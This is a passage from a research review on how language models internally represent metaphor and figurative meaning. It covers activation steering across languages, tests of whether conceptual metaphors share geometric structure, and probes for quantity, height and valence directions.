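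The model may instead have learned "unfriendly" as a second sense of "icy," since that is an established meaning of the word, without learning a general mapping between temperature and affection. The prompt may also help, because its first example explains a warm welcome as "affectionate and emotionally inviting," and a model could reach "unfriendly" by taking the opposite.

Other outputs show how crude the steering can be. Steering changed the model's description of "clear broth" from "transparent and free from impurities" to "transparent and easy to understand," which counted as a success even though it combines a literal sense with a metaphorical one. Another counted success came when the model was steered toward literal language and described a "smooth player" as having a flat, even surface and being "not necessarily emotionally complex." The last phrase suggests that the intervention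 inserted the contrast between literal and emotional meanings into the answer.

### Steering across languages

A metaphoricity direction might work in other languages if it is more than a preference for the English word "metaphoric." Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* with English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. They used Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct. The current version of the study covers idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm. An early version also included simile, for which they had data only in English and Chinese.

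Each combination of language and category, such as German metaphor, had its own direction. This was the difference between the mean last-token activations for up to 500 figurative examples and for an equal number of literal photo captions, scaled to length one.

They then gave the model new captions and asked it, in the caption's language, to continue the sentence, without mentioning figurative language. While the model processed the prompt, they added the direction to the activations at one layer, with a strength based on the typical length of those activations. They used DeepSeek-v4-flash to judge whether each continuation contained the intended type of figurative language. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 93.5 percent of 800 outputs in English and Chinese.

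This design avoids the problem of directions that encode the model's upcoming answer, because no label appears in the prompt and none of the directions came from a classification task. Random vectors of the same size had little effect. In Italian, for example, the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that were figurative rose from 7.6 to 23.2 percent with the Italian directions, but only to 8.2 percent with random vectors. Within a single language, steering significantly increased metaphor in 21 of 24 combinations of model and language, but sarcasm in only 6 of 16.

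Directions also worked in languages other than the ones they were derived from. Across 408 comparisons, the average rate of the intended category rose from 12.1 to 20.4 percent, with 233 significant increases and 6 significant decreases. The rate rose most for metaphor, from 32.2 to 49.4 percent, and by only one percentage point for sarcasm. The average gain was about 12 points in the Qwen models, 6.4 in Ministral and 3.5 in Llama.

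How well a language's directions worked in other languages did not predict how well steering worked in that language. In Qwen3-8B, directions from Bengali raised the rates of idiom, metaphor and irony in other languages by an average of 22.6 points, but directions from other languages slightly lowered the rates in Bengali. The direction seems to strengthen a tendency that the model must already have in the target language, and these models rarely produce figurative Bengali.

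Steering also made the text less coherent. In Qwen3-8B, cross-lingual steering raised the share of outputs with serious coherence problems from 1.5 to 20.9 percent. Most of the gain in metaphor remained when Liu and colleagues counted only reasonably coherent outputs. The share of outputs that were both metaphorical and reasonably coherent rose from 8.5 to 17.9 percent. On English prompts, doubling the strength of steering toward metaphor lowered average coherence from 3.93 to 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 4 and produced fewer metaphors.

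### What the languages share

To find out whether the directions have something in common, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions from the other five languages, or from as many as had data. Call this average $m$, scaled to length one, and let $v$ be the target language's own direction. They then removed the shared component from $v$:

$$r=v-(v\cdot m)\,m$$

They scaled the remainder $r$ back to length one and steered with it at the same strength.

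The remainder, which is the direction with the shared component removed, produced less figurative language than the full direction in all 24 model-language averages. The average $m$, which contains nothing from the target language, did at least as well as that language's own direction in 15 of the 24. In one clear case, Qwen3-8B in English, the unsteered rate was 10.2 percent. The English directions raised it to 21.9 percent, and the directions from the other languages raised it to 29.8 percent. With the shared component removed, the English directions gave 8.6 percent, below the unsteered rate.

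Italian metaphor was an exception. In the same model, the full direction added 55.8 points and the remainder still added 48.0. Most of the effect came from something specific to the Italian data, possibly the source of the examples rather than the language.

The shared component may not be specific to metaphor either. As a control, Liu and colleagues averaged directions for the wrong categories, steering toward metaphor with directions for idiom, irony and sarcasm. In English and Chinese, directions for the right categories raised the average rate from 16.1 to 25.3 percent, and those for the wrong ones raised it to 22.8 percent. For Chinese metaphor, the wrong directions did better than the right ones in three of the four models. All the directions start from literal captions, so part of what they share could be a general shift away from the style of a photo caption.

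An experiment with different literal examples supports this suspicion for one model. Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal sentences from the same sources as the metaphors, and tested on Wikipedia text. Qwen3-8B's average gain for metaphor fell from 5.8 points to −1.8, while Llama's rose slightly, from 4.8 to 6.0.

A small pilot gives better evidence for a metaphor direction because it compares sentences with roughly the same meaning. DeepSeek wrote pairs such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally," and the researchers used 50 English pairs and 50 Chinese pairs to build a direction for each language in Qwen3-8B. On 100 English captions, the English direction raised the rate of metaphor from 30 percent to 76 percent, and the Chinese direction raised it to 83 percent. On Chinese captions, the Chinese direction raised the rate from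 49 percent to 86 percent, and the English direction raised it to 83 percent. Differences in topic can hardly explain these increases, but differences in style and concreteness still could.

In one of the main experiments, Qwen3-8B continued a caption about a house interior. Without steering, it described countertops and a large kitchen island. When steered with a direction from German metaphors, it wrote that the kitchen becomes "the heart of the home." The German examples made a metaphor more likely, but that stock English phrase, like "unfriendly" for "icy," must have come from elsewhere in the model.

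## Comparing the two domains of one metaphor

When Li and colleagues steered Llama toward metaphor, it explained "icy" as "unfriendly," but the steering vector did not supply the link between cold and unfriendliness. Finding such a link requires comparing the source and target domains of a single conceptual metaphor. Cowley and colleagues did this for IMPORTANCE IS SIZE, ARGUMENT IS WAR and IDEAS ARE FOOD. They tested whether the two domains have the same internal pattern, which is possible even if they share no direction.

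### A vector for each concept

Most of the work used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with 26 layers. Each concept had its own difference-of-means vector, built from 72 prompts. For the metaphors, the prompts asked for short scenes. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote these prompts and two replies to each, one that featured the concept and one that avoided its domain.

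Cowley and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations over every token of the replies and scaled each concept's vector to length one. Because the average covers every token, the vector for "attack", for example, represents the word along with whatever else Gemini tends to put in a scene with an armed assault.

To check the vectors, they steered Gemma with each one while it answered new prompts. A second Gemini model rated the answers from 0 to 2, and an answer scored above zero only if it was fluent, addressed the prompt and brought in the vector's concept. On a shortened version of this test, the vectors for the metaphors and for a later experiment on professions averaged 1.33 at layer 10. Three of the 94 vectors failed at every steering strength.

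The analysis then turns to moves, which are differences between the vectors for two concepts in one domain. For the move from "attack" to "surrender", subtracting the first vector from the second removes what they share, such as associations with soldiers and a battlefield, and keeps what differs.

### Two tables of moves

The comparison is a form of representational similarity analysis. According to *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019), Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed this method in 2008 to relate the different kinds of data that neuroscientists collect. A researcher cannot compare a brain scan with a language model number by number, but can measure how much every pair of stimuli differs in each and check whether the two sets of differences agree. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019) applied the method to brain scans and several language models, including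 BERT.

Cowley and colleagues applied it to two domains inside one model. For each domain, they made a table of the cosine distance between every pair of moves:

$$D[(i,j),(k,l)]=1-\cos\left(m_{i\to j},\,m_{k\to l}\right)$$

The eleven concepts of war give 55 moves and 1,485 pairs of moves, as do the eleven concepts of argument. The researchers matched each concept of war to a concept of argument in advance, so every entry in the war table has a counterpart in the argument table.

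They then compared the two tables using Spearman's ρ, which depends only on the rank of each entry. It equals 1 if both domains put the pairs of moves in the same order and is near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They chose ranks because earlier work had found that, for concepts far apart in the space, the order of cosine distances reflects differences in meaning better than their size does.

### Why a random pairing scores above zero

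A correlation of 0.6 between two such tables sounds high, but wrong pairings can come close to it. Suppose a domain has four concepts that are all equally unlike, with vectors $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of length one at right angles to each other. The moves from $a$ to $b$ and from $a$ to $c$ both subtract $a$, which makes them similar:

$$\cos(b-a,\;c-a)=\frac{a\cdot a}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

The moves from $a$ to $b$ and from $c$ to $d$ share no concept, and their cosine is 0. In this domain, the cosine between two moves depends only on whether they share a concept and at which end they share it. Shuffling the names of the concepts does not change this pattern. Two domains of this kind would therefore have a correlation of 1 under every pairing of their concepts, including incorrect ones.

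Some real concepts are more alike than others, so the effect is weaker in practice. It is strongest in small domains, where a larger share of move pairs have a concept in common. With $n$ concepts, that share is $4/(n+1)$, which is a third for eleven concepts and 57 percent for six.

Cowley and colleagues handled this with a permutation null of up to 5,000 shuffled pairings. A p-value for such a test is

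$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real pairing}}{1+\text{number of shuffles}}$$

If the real pairing beats all 5,000 shuffles, p is about 0.0002. They counted a relationship as encoded if p was below 0.05.

Permutation nulls have overturned results elsewhere. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) reexamined the claim that different kinds of neural networks represent the world more similarly as they get larger. They showed that several standard similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations and tend to rise with network size. After they corrected for this with shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbors remained.

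They also warned against searching many layers and reporting the best one. If four layers were independent and a model had no real match, at least one layer would have a p-value below 0.05 about 19 percent of the time. They recommend also taking the best layer's score from each shuffle and comparing the real best score with those. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same correction, applying each shuffle to every layer at once. Cowley and colleagues tested each layer separately, so a metaphor that passes at every layer is much better evidence than one that passes at only some.

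### Water and temperature

In their worked example, which is not a metaphor, they asked whether words for states of water have the same arrangement as temperatures in degrees. They used 18 water words on three scales. One runs from ice to steam through slush, dew, fog and a puddle; another covers hail, snow, frost, sleet, rain and steam; and the third runs from icy water to boiling water. They matched each word to its partner by nominal temperature, such as 1 °C for icy water and 100 °C for boiling water.

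Suppose, for example, that the move from icy to boiling water is more like the move from cold to hot than like the move from cool to warm. The test then checks whether the move from 1 to 100 °C is also more like the move from 8 to 55 °C than like the move from 15 to 35 °C.

At layer 10 of Gemma, the correlation was 0.62 (p ≤ 0.0002). Shuffled pairings averaged 0.31, and 95 percent of them were below about 0.41. Fahrenheit temperatures also gave a correlation of 0.62. The correlation was significant at all nine layers tested and was highest at layers 4 and 5, at 0.64 to 0.66.

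The moves pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with an average cosine of 0.07 between a water move and its Celsius counterpart. At layer 0 the average cosine was −0.01, but the tables already correlated at 0.56. This is good evidence that two domains can have similar arrangements without sharing a direction for "warmer."

Even within one domain, the moves shared only a weak common direction. The average cosine was 0.16 among the water moves and 0.24 among the Celsius moves, although all ran from colder to warmer. Cowley and colleagues suggest that this is because the concepts lie along curves.

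They also looked for shared features using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation into a few features from a learned list of thousands. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features. Across all pairs, the overlap averaged 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.012 for mismatched pairs.

The temperature vectors are the weak part of this experiment. They came from fixed sentences in which only the number and the unit changed, such as a statement that the thermometer reads about −20 °C, so the Celsius vectors may largely represent numbers rather than temperatures. In the shortened steering test at layer 10, 153 of the 400 temperature and water vectors also failed to produce the concept at any strength. The Fahrenheit result adds little independent support because it used the same prompts, sentences and water words.

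### The three metaphors

For the metaphors, the researchers wrote out 32 pairs of concepts.

| Size and importance | War and argument | Food and ideas |
|---|---|---|
| microscopic, trivial | attack, criticize | cook, devise |
| tiny, negligible | defend, justify | swallow, accept |
| small, minor | ally, supporter | digest, comprehend |
| medium-sized, middling | strategy, reasoning | chew, ponder |
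| sizable, noteworthy | retreat, back down | taste, consider |
| large, significant | surrender, concede | spoon-feed, oversimplify |
| huge, important | shoot down, rebut | regurgitate, recite |
| enormous, crucial | demolish, refute | recipe, method |
| colossal, momentous | weapon, evidence | ingredient, component |
| | stronghold, conviction | stale, unoriginal |
| | ceasefire, agree to disagree | fresh, novel |
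| | | appetite, curiosity |

Gemini had to use every source concept literally, without similes or other comparisons. An attack was an armed assault, and digesting was something a body does to food. If the text for "attack" had included attacks on someone's argument, a match between war and argument would be no surprise. The instructions keep the metaphor out of the text, but a model may still associate "attack" with criticism when the word appears in a war scene.

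The table below gives the number of layers, out of four, at which each metaphor passed. The two larger models have 64 layers, and the researchers tested them at the same relative depths as Gemma.

| Metaphor | Gemma-2-2B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ARGUMENT IS WAR | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| IDEAS ARE FOOD | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The first two metaphors passed at every layer of every model, so the choice of layer cannot explain their results. The strong result for ARGUMENT IS WAR is surprising because the metaphor has no single scale and Hoover found few signs of it in ordinary uses of "argument."

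The replication rules out a quirk of Gemma, but the result could still come from a quirk of the text, because all three models read the same passages by Gemini. For IMPORTANCE IS SIZE, the instructions to Gemini named each concept's neighbors on its own scale. "Small," for example, had to be close to "tiny" and "medium-sized" but distinct from both. Without this detail, Gemini had used "massive" for both "sizable" and "colossal." The instructions never mentioned the other domain, but they encouraged Gemini to write two graded series, which might make the two domains more alike.

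ARGUMENT IS WAR and IDEAS ARE FOOD have a different problem, which is that their correct pairs mostly join concepts of the same kind, such as two actions ("surrender" and "concede") or two things ("weapon" and "evidence"). A random shuffle often joins an action with a thing. If the model only separated actions from things within each domain, the correct pairing would beat most shuffles even if the model had no connection between war and argument. A stricter null would shuffle concepts only within their own kind, which would still allow 720 pairings for the six actions in the war list.

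Hidden variables of this sort are a known problem. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) compares language models with people who picked the odd one out of three words, and attributes the match between them to concreteness. Concreteness could also matter here if, for instance, "weapon" is more concrete than "strategy" and "evidence" is more concrete than "reasoning."

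### Removing weak pairs

Vectors that fail to steer may not represent their concepts well. Cowley and colleagues therefore removed the pairs with the lowest steering scores, a few at a time, and repeated the test.

ARGUMENT IS WAR held up best. In Gemma, it remained significant at all four layers without the three weakest of its eleven pairs, and at three layers without the weakest five. IMPORTANCE IS SIZE remained significant at every layer with 20 percent of its nine pairs removed, which rounds down to one pair, but it lost significance at layers 10 and 15 when a second pair was removed.

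The result for IDEAS ARE FOOD was fragile. At layer 10, it lost significance when the researchers removed "swallow" and "accept," the one pair that had failed at steering. The correlation rose, but so did the null. In Qwen, removing a single pair was enough to eliminate significance at both depths tested. The researchers call this metaphor marginal in all three models and suspect that they had too few pairs to detect a modest effect.

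Steering success does not seem to predict the geometric result well. Qwen had the least effective vectors, and 29 of its 94 vectors for metaphors and professions never worked, yet its geometry matched about as often as OLMo's.

### Concepts or moves

The researchers also compared the concepts directly, without taking differences. They measured the cosine distance between every pair of concepts within each domain, then correlated the two domains' distances. Temperature still matched at every layer of Gemma, as did IMPORTANCE IS SIZE. ARGUMENT IS WAR and IDEAS ARE FOOD matched at none. In the larger models, the only change for the metaphors was that ARGUMENT IS WAR matched at two of four layers in Qwen.

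Cowley and colleagues conclude that moves remove irrelevant meaning, leaving the part that the two domains share. That is a reasonable explanation, but the moves contain no extra information. The dot product of any two moves depends only on dot products between concepts:

$$(v_j-v_i)\cdot(v_l-v_k)=v_j\cdot v_l-v_j\cdot v_k-v_i\cdot v_l+v_i\cdot v_k$$

The concept vectors all have length one, so each term on the right is a cosine between two concepts. The lengths of the moves can be computed from the same cosines, so both tests summarize the same numbers. For two of the three metaphors, the result depends on the choice of test. Testing a new set of metaphors, with moves chosen as the measure in advance, would be a useful check.

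### Professions

The researchers expected an analogy between professions to work as well. They chose medicine, law, dentistry, real estate and teaching, which form ten pairs, and gave each profession the same six roles. For example, doctor, patient and clinic correspond to lawyer, client and law firm.

Only two of the ten pairs passed at layer 10, medicine with dentistry (ρ = 0.92, p = 0.003) and law with teaching (ρ = 0.91, p = 0.012). If the tests were independent and no pair had a real match, two or more would pass about 9 percent of the time. The null is necessary because shuffled pairings can also have high correlations. Law and real estate had a correlation of 0.81, but 47 percent of their shuffled pairings had one at least as high.

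Cowley and colleagues suggest that the professions are too close together for the test to work, because their many other similarities obscure the analogy. At layer 10, the average cosine between concepts from different professions was 0.76, compared with 0.87 within a profession. For the three metaphors, the two domains had an average cosine between 0.39 and 0.59.

The individual pairs give this explanation little support. Law and teaching, one of the closest pairs, passed, while law and dentistry, one of the most distant, failed. Six roles may be too few. The results also count somewhat against the idea that matching kinds is enough for a pair to pass, because every pair of professions matches people with people and places with places. But because the null is so high, the test could easily have missed an effect.

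For professions, direction was a clearer signal than arrangement. In all ten pairs, corresponding moves, such as doctor to patient and lawyer to client, had a higher average cosine than 95 percent of shuffled pairings. For medicine and law, the average cosine was 0.43, above the threshold of 0.20, so corresponding moves tend to point in somewhat the same direction, even though the two arrangements did not match significantly (p = 0.149).

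### Arrangement and direction

Cowley and colleagues mainly conclude that models encode these relationships in the arrangement of concepts and not in a specific direction for each link. Their measurements support a weaker version of the claim about directions. The table gives the average cosine between corresponding moves in Gemma, with the 95th percentile for shuffled pairings in parentheses. The average for shuffled pairings was zero.

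| Layer | IMPORTANCE IS SIZE | ARGUMENT IS WAR | IDEAS ARE FOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.226 (0.110) | 0.144 (0.069) | 0.141 (0.057) |
| 10 | 0.234 (0.120) | 0.120 (0.075) | 0.110 (0.068) |
| 15 | 0.248 (0.124) | 0.083 (0.076) | 0.117 (0.072) |
| 20 | 0.180 (0.093) | 0.066 (0.062) | 0.101 (0.055) |

Every value is above its threshold, so each metaphor does have a small shared directional part. For ARGUMENT IS WAR, it barely clears the threshold at the two deeper layers. It is largest at every layer for IMPORTANCE IS SIZE, the only one of the three that consists of two ordered scales. That fits the expectation that a shared axis suits scalar metaphors best. (The researchers give no null for the water and temperature cosines, so it is unclear whether 0.07 is more than chance.)

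Whether a cosine of 0.234 counts as small depends on the purpose. Steering one unit along a size move would change the projection on the corresponding importance move by about a quarter of a unit. But the same cosine is compatible with a common direction that accounts for nearly half the length of every move. If each move were of unit length and had a component of 0.48 along that direction, and the rest of the size and importance moves were unrelated, their cosine would be 0.48 × 0.48, or about 0.23.

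That direction might encode intensity in general rather than the metaphor. "Colossal" and "momentous" are both extreme words, and a general direction for intensity would raise the cosine similarity between many pairs of scales. Comparing size with a scale that English speakers do not describe in terms of size would help distinguish the two possibilities.

It is also unclear how much the match in arrangement depends on the common direction, since two domains that vary along the same direction tend to have similar patterns. The water example shows that a match can exist without a common direction. A researcher could test this for the metaphors by removing the common direction from both domains and recalculating ρ.

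### Counterparts in small trained models

In some networks, a single direction encodes a correspondence between two domains. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a single-layer transformer on invented facts about 20 entities. The entities formed two groups with the same pattern of relations, and a special token meant "the counterpart of." The model learned to name counterparts it had not seen in training, but only after it had memorized the facts and learned to combine them.

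It did so roughly by adding one vector $f$, the representation of the special token:

$$t_i\approx s_i+f$$

If every concept in one domain differed from its counterpart in the other by the same vector, corresponding moves within the two domains would be identical and have a cosine of 1. In Gemma, the highest average cosine for any of the three metaphors was 0.248, so the difference between counterparts is not constant.

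Minegishi and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They described two small groups of meaningless entities with the same relations, then asked the models to match an entity in one group to its counterpart in the other. In the later layers, the models' representations of counterparts moved closer together as the right answer became more probable. They found similar signs on a benchmark of analogies in natural language. Most of this evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge.

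The two studies may be compatible. A model could represent size and importance along separate directions when it processes text about colossal statues, and along more similar directions when a sentence compares the two. Cowley and colleagues used only text without such comparisons, so their results describe how the model represents size and importance in literal scenes. Those results would not reveal a direction that appears only when the text uses the metaphor.

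### Whether the model uses the match

Cowley and colleagues suspect that models arrange distant domains alike because this makes the domains easy to compare, though they say they have not shown it. Steering with the vector for "attack" can make Gemma write about attacks, but this does not show whether Gemma uses the pattern that war and argument share. They write that showing this would require evidence about the model's internal circuits.

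Similar geometry can be a poor guide to what a network computes. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a case in which two small trained networks computed whether a sum was odd or even, each from its own set of inputs. In representational similarity analysis, these two networks were less similar to each other than either was to a third that computed only simple linear features, because the simple features dominated the comparison.

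A study of line breaks is a template for what is missing. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, continues text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and how wide the lines are, then work out whether the next word will fit.

The model represents character count and line width each along a curve. The average activations for character counts from 1 to 150 lie mostly in a six-dimensional subspace, where they form a twisting line. In the residual stream, the directions for a character count and an equal line width have a cosine of at most about 0.25, so by that measure alone the two quantities look only loosely related.

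The model compares the current line's character count with the line width in its attention heads. Each head multiplies the activation at the current token by one learned matrix and the activations at earlier tokens by another, then takes most of its information from the tokens where the two results match best. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose matrices rotate the curve representing one quantity onto the curve representing the other, with a small offset. The cosine between a character count and a slightly larger line width is then close to 1, whereas a randomly chosen head in the same layer produces almost no alignment. When the current line is nearly full, the head therefore attends to the previous line break, and its output signals to the rest of the model that the line is about to end.

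To test this account, they removed the subspace for the character count, which had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the line had 42 characters out of 50 and the next word was "aluminum," which would not fit. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also disrupted the prediction by inserting two "at" signs, which mark positions in records of changes to computer code. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend to the previous line break, and the signs drew part of their attention away from it.

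A cosine of 0.25 in the residual stream does not prevent a precise comparison if some part of the model has a matrix that aligns the two domains. Low cosines for metaphors are therefore less discouraging, but much more remains to be found. Line width and character count are measurements of the same kind, and training on fixed-width text repeatedly requires a model to compare them to predict line breaks. No similar relationship or training task is known for war and argument.

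A similar study of ARGUMENT IS WAR would look for a head or layer that moves the representation of "surrender" toward that of "concede" when the model reads that a debater surrendered the point. Disabling that head or layer should damage the model's understanding of this sentence more than its understanding of sentences about literal surrenders or plainly worded sentences about debates.

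## Evidence on height, quantity and goodness

The simplest test of MORE IS UP would be to find a direction for height and a direction for quantity in the same model and measure the angle between them. A limited search found no study that does this in a language model's activations, and none that compares height with goodness, though one may exist. The closest result for a named metaphor comes from Cowley and colleagues, who found only a weak shared direction for IMPORTANCE IS SIZE.

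Researchers have instead looked separately for directions that encode the size of a number, position in space and pleasantness, and they have measured the angles between many other scales.

### The size of a number

Most work on quantity in language models uses numerals. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes read the logarithm of a number from the activations of Mistral-7B. For decimals and scientific notation in a purpose-built dataset, the probes explained more than 99.8 percent of the variance. On numbers from real scientific papers, they explained 51 percent, and their typical error was 19 percent of the number's value. The researchers suggest that numbers play many roles in papers and that the model may represent these roles in different subspaces.

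On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses about whether models space numbers this way. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences each, averaged the activations for each number, and measured the distance between every pair. At the best layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, differences in the logarithm explained 83 to 88 percent of the variation in these distances, while differences in the numbers themselves explained 14 to 32 percent. The logarithm also fit better for durations (from a second to a year) and lengths (from a meter to 1,000 kilometers), at all 16 layers he focused on in both Llama and a Mistral model.

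This regularity weakens one possible argument for MORE IS UP. If a model also spaced heights by ratio, the distances among heights would follow the same pattern as those among quantities, but also the same pattern as those among durations. The match would therefore not be evidence for a metaphor that links height to quantity in particular.

Cacioli then fitted a direction for size. The fit was perfect at every layer, but this is weak evidence because the probe had 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit. Pushing activations along the direction is a more informative test. In early layers, this affected the model's comparisons of quantities 4.1 times as much as pushing along random directions did. In later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. Both models also performed at chance when asked to compare durations or lengths, despite the orderly spacing in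 their activations.

Models may represent size in other ways besides a direction. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined single neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The best neuron in each model tracked number size with a correlation of 0.68 to 0.98 on held-out numbers. Some neurons respond more strongly as numbers grow, while others respond most to a particular size. Ranking neurons by linear correlation found only the first kind, and a search for a single direction has the same bias. Wu and colleagues found the second kind by fitting a curve.

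*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) describes the input vectors for numbers as combinations of waves, in a pattern that many models share. In a wave that repeats every ten, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 have the same value, so the wave distinguishes last digits but not overall size. This pattern is compatible with Cacioli's result because he concentrated on the later half of the network, where the model has already processed the input vectors.

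All of these studies concern numerals, whereas MORE IS UP concerns relative amounts, such as an increase in prices. A direction that orders 3, 30 and 300 might not order "few," "some" and "many."

### Position in space

There is much less evidence on height. Wu and colleagues used a linear probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of every model they tested. But latitude is not height, even though maps put north at the top and English speakers say "up north." The lengths in Cacioli's study have no vertical direction either.

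*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) studies up and down in models that take images as well as text. These models divide an image into patches and use codes for each patch's position. The researchers mirrored the codes for vertical position and measured how many answers to up-down questions changed. The share of answers that changed was higher with mirroring than with the stronger of the control rearrangements, by 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 27 in InternVL3-2B. In a smaller Qwen model, the difference was 10 points and could have been due to chance. On another set of images, the difference ranged from 33 to 58 points.

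These models therefore use a vertical coordinate for image patches, but the study does not connect it to the word "high," let alone to high prices.

The nearest precedent using text alone is work from 2022 by Grand and colleagues, cited in *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*. They found directions in static word vectors that matched people's judgments of how large, dangerous or wet things are. Size is closer to height than latitude is, but it is still a different scale, since a snake can be long without being tall.

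### Pleasant and unpleasant

Valence, psychologists' term for the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, has much better support as a direction than height does. In *Emo-H2A*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a valence direction to control a robot's facial expressions. They took 50 very pleasant and 50 very unpleasant words from a lexicon that people had rated, averaged each group's output vectors (the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens), and subtracted one average from the other. In six models, the positions of other words along this direction correlated with human ratings at 0.76 to 0.84.

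They also checked whether the reading depends on context. In 200 pairs of texts, the same cheerful quotation followed either a good situation, which made it sincere, or a bad one, which made it sarcastic. In the smallest model, on a scale from −1 to 1, the average reading was 0.19 lower for the sarcastic version, and the reading at a single positive word, such as "well," was 0.22 lower. The reading may reflect the bad situation, because a plainly negative quotation in the same situation gave a similar result. Even so, a word's reading can change with the words before it, so "rose" could have a lower valence after "unemployment" than after "wages."

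Removing a valence direction can also damage a model's judgments. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removing it lowered accuracy at classifying movie reviews by 5.5 percentage points in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which left the last model at chance. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one point on average. The drops from removing the valence direction are far larger than the one or two points that Khan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5 models with their stricter control. Adding the direction steered the text of Llama and Mistral models but not of Qwen or Gemma models.

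The layer chosen could affect a comparison between "good" and "up." *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes an experiment by Venkatesh on three small models in which negative valence was concentrated in early layers, while positive valence peaked in the middle to late layers. An axis from bad to good at any one layer might therefore represent one end better than the other.

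There is also more than one kind of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) built directions for moral, grammatical and economic goodness in an OpenAI model that turns each text into a single vector. The moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.58, but the moral and economic ones at −0.06. Sentences' positions along the grammatical direction correlated at only 0.14 with people's ratings of grammar, compared with 0.68 for their ratings of morality, so a direction built from words about grammar mostly measured morality. An axis built from "high" and "low" could likewise measure something other than height.

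### Twenty-eight scales in one space

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, by Austin Kozlowski, Callin Dai and Andrei Boutyline, comes closest to testing for a shared axis. They studied 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, in three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. To build the axis for each scale, they took the vector differences between ten pairs of opposites, scaled each difference to length one so that unusually long ones would not dominate, and averaged the results. The vectors come from the models' embedding matrices, which supply each token's starting vector, so the study does not test activations.

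The comparison data came from a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. Across 301 words, the correlation between a word's position along an axis and its average rating ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale.

People's ratings of words on different scales tend to be correlated. For example, they often rate the same words as both soft and kind. The Gemma vectors have a similar pattern. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline used principal components analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which data vary most. Three dimensions captured 40 to 55 percent of the variation in the words' positions on all 28 axes, compared with about 11 percent if the axes had been unrelated. The main dimension ran from bad to good in all three models. The researchers compared the second, which ran from bland and blank to savory and colorful, to vibrancy, and the third to activity.

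In the 12-billion-parameter model, many pairs of axes were nearly perpendicular, but a large share had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Pairs of scales whose ratings rose and fell together in the survey also tended to have higher cosines, with a correlation of 0.76. The researchers then tried Park and colleagues' transformation, which reduces the overlap between axes. It also reduced the average match with human ratings by about a fifth, which suggests that some of the overlap carries information about what words mean to people.

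The researchers then moved a word along one axis and asked the model about another. For example, they pushed "winter" toward "beautiful" and asked whether the model associated it more with "kind" or "cruel." The push was 35 percent of the length of the word's vector, and they rescaled the result to the original length. If the two axes have a cosine of 0.2, such a push moves the word along the second axis by only about 7 percent of its length, yet the model's answers changed. In the smallest model, pushing along one axis changed answers about the most closely aligned other scales by about ten percentage points on average. The change increased with the cosine in all three models (p < .001).

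The paper's text names no scales for height, size or quantity. Its introduction mentions that people tend to consider strong things big, but the paper doesn't report a test of that link.

Kozlowski and Boutyline later applied the same approach to activations, using 360 words and 32 scales. In Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the words' positions on the scales correlated with human ratings at more than 0.3 on the weakest scales and more than 0.8 on the strongest. The researchers steered only at the word being rated, such as "piano," and not at the point where the model produced its answer. This makes it less likely that steering simply forced a particular answer. Changes on other scales still grew with the cosine between those scales and the steered one.

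The changes were much smaller in the 70B model, but steering was also about ten times less effective there on the scale it targeted. The choice of layer may be partly why. Kozlowski and Boutyline steered the larger model halfway through the network. Wu and colleagues tested several layers on held-out concepts and found that the best one was about 80 percent of the way through every model in their main series, although they steered toward concepts such as Paris rather than along scales.

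Wu and colleagues also found that steering worked better for concrete concepts, such as cities and objects, than for abstract ones. This would complicate a test of whether MORE IS UP works only from height to quantity. If pushing a word toward "up" changed judgments of "more" more strongly than pushing it toward "more" changed judgments of "up", the reason might only be that height is more concrete than quantity.

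### Spatial intuitions in models' answers

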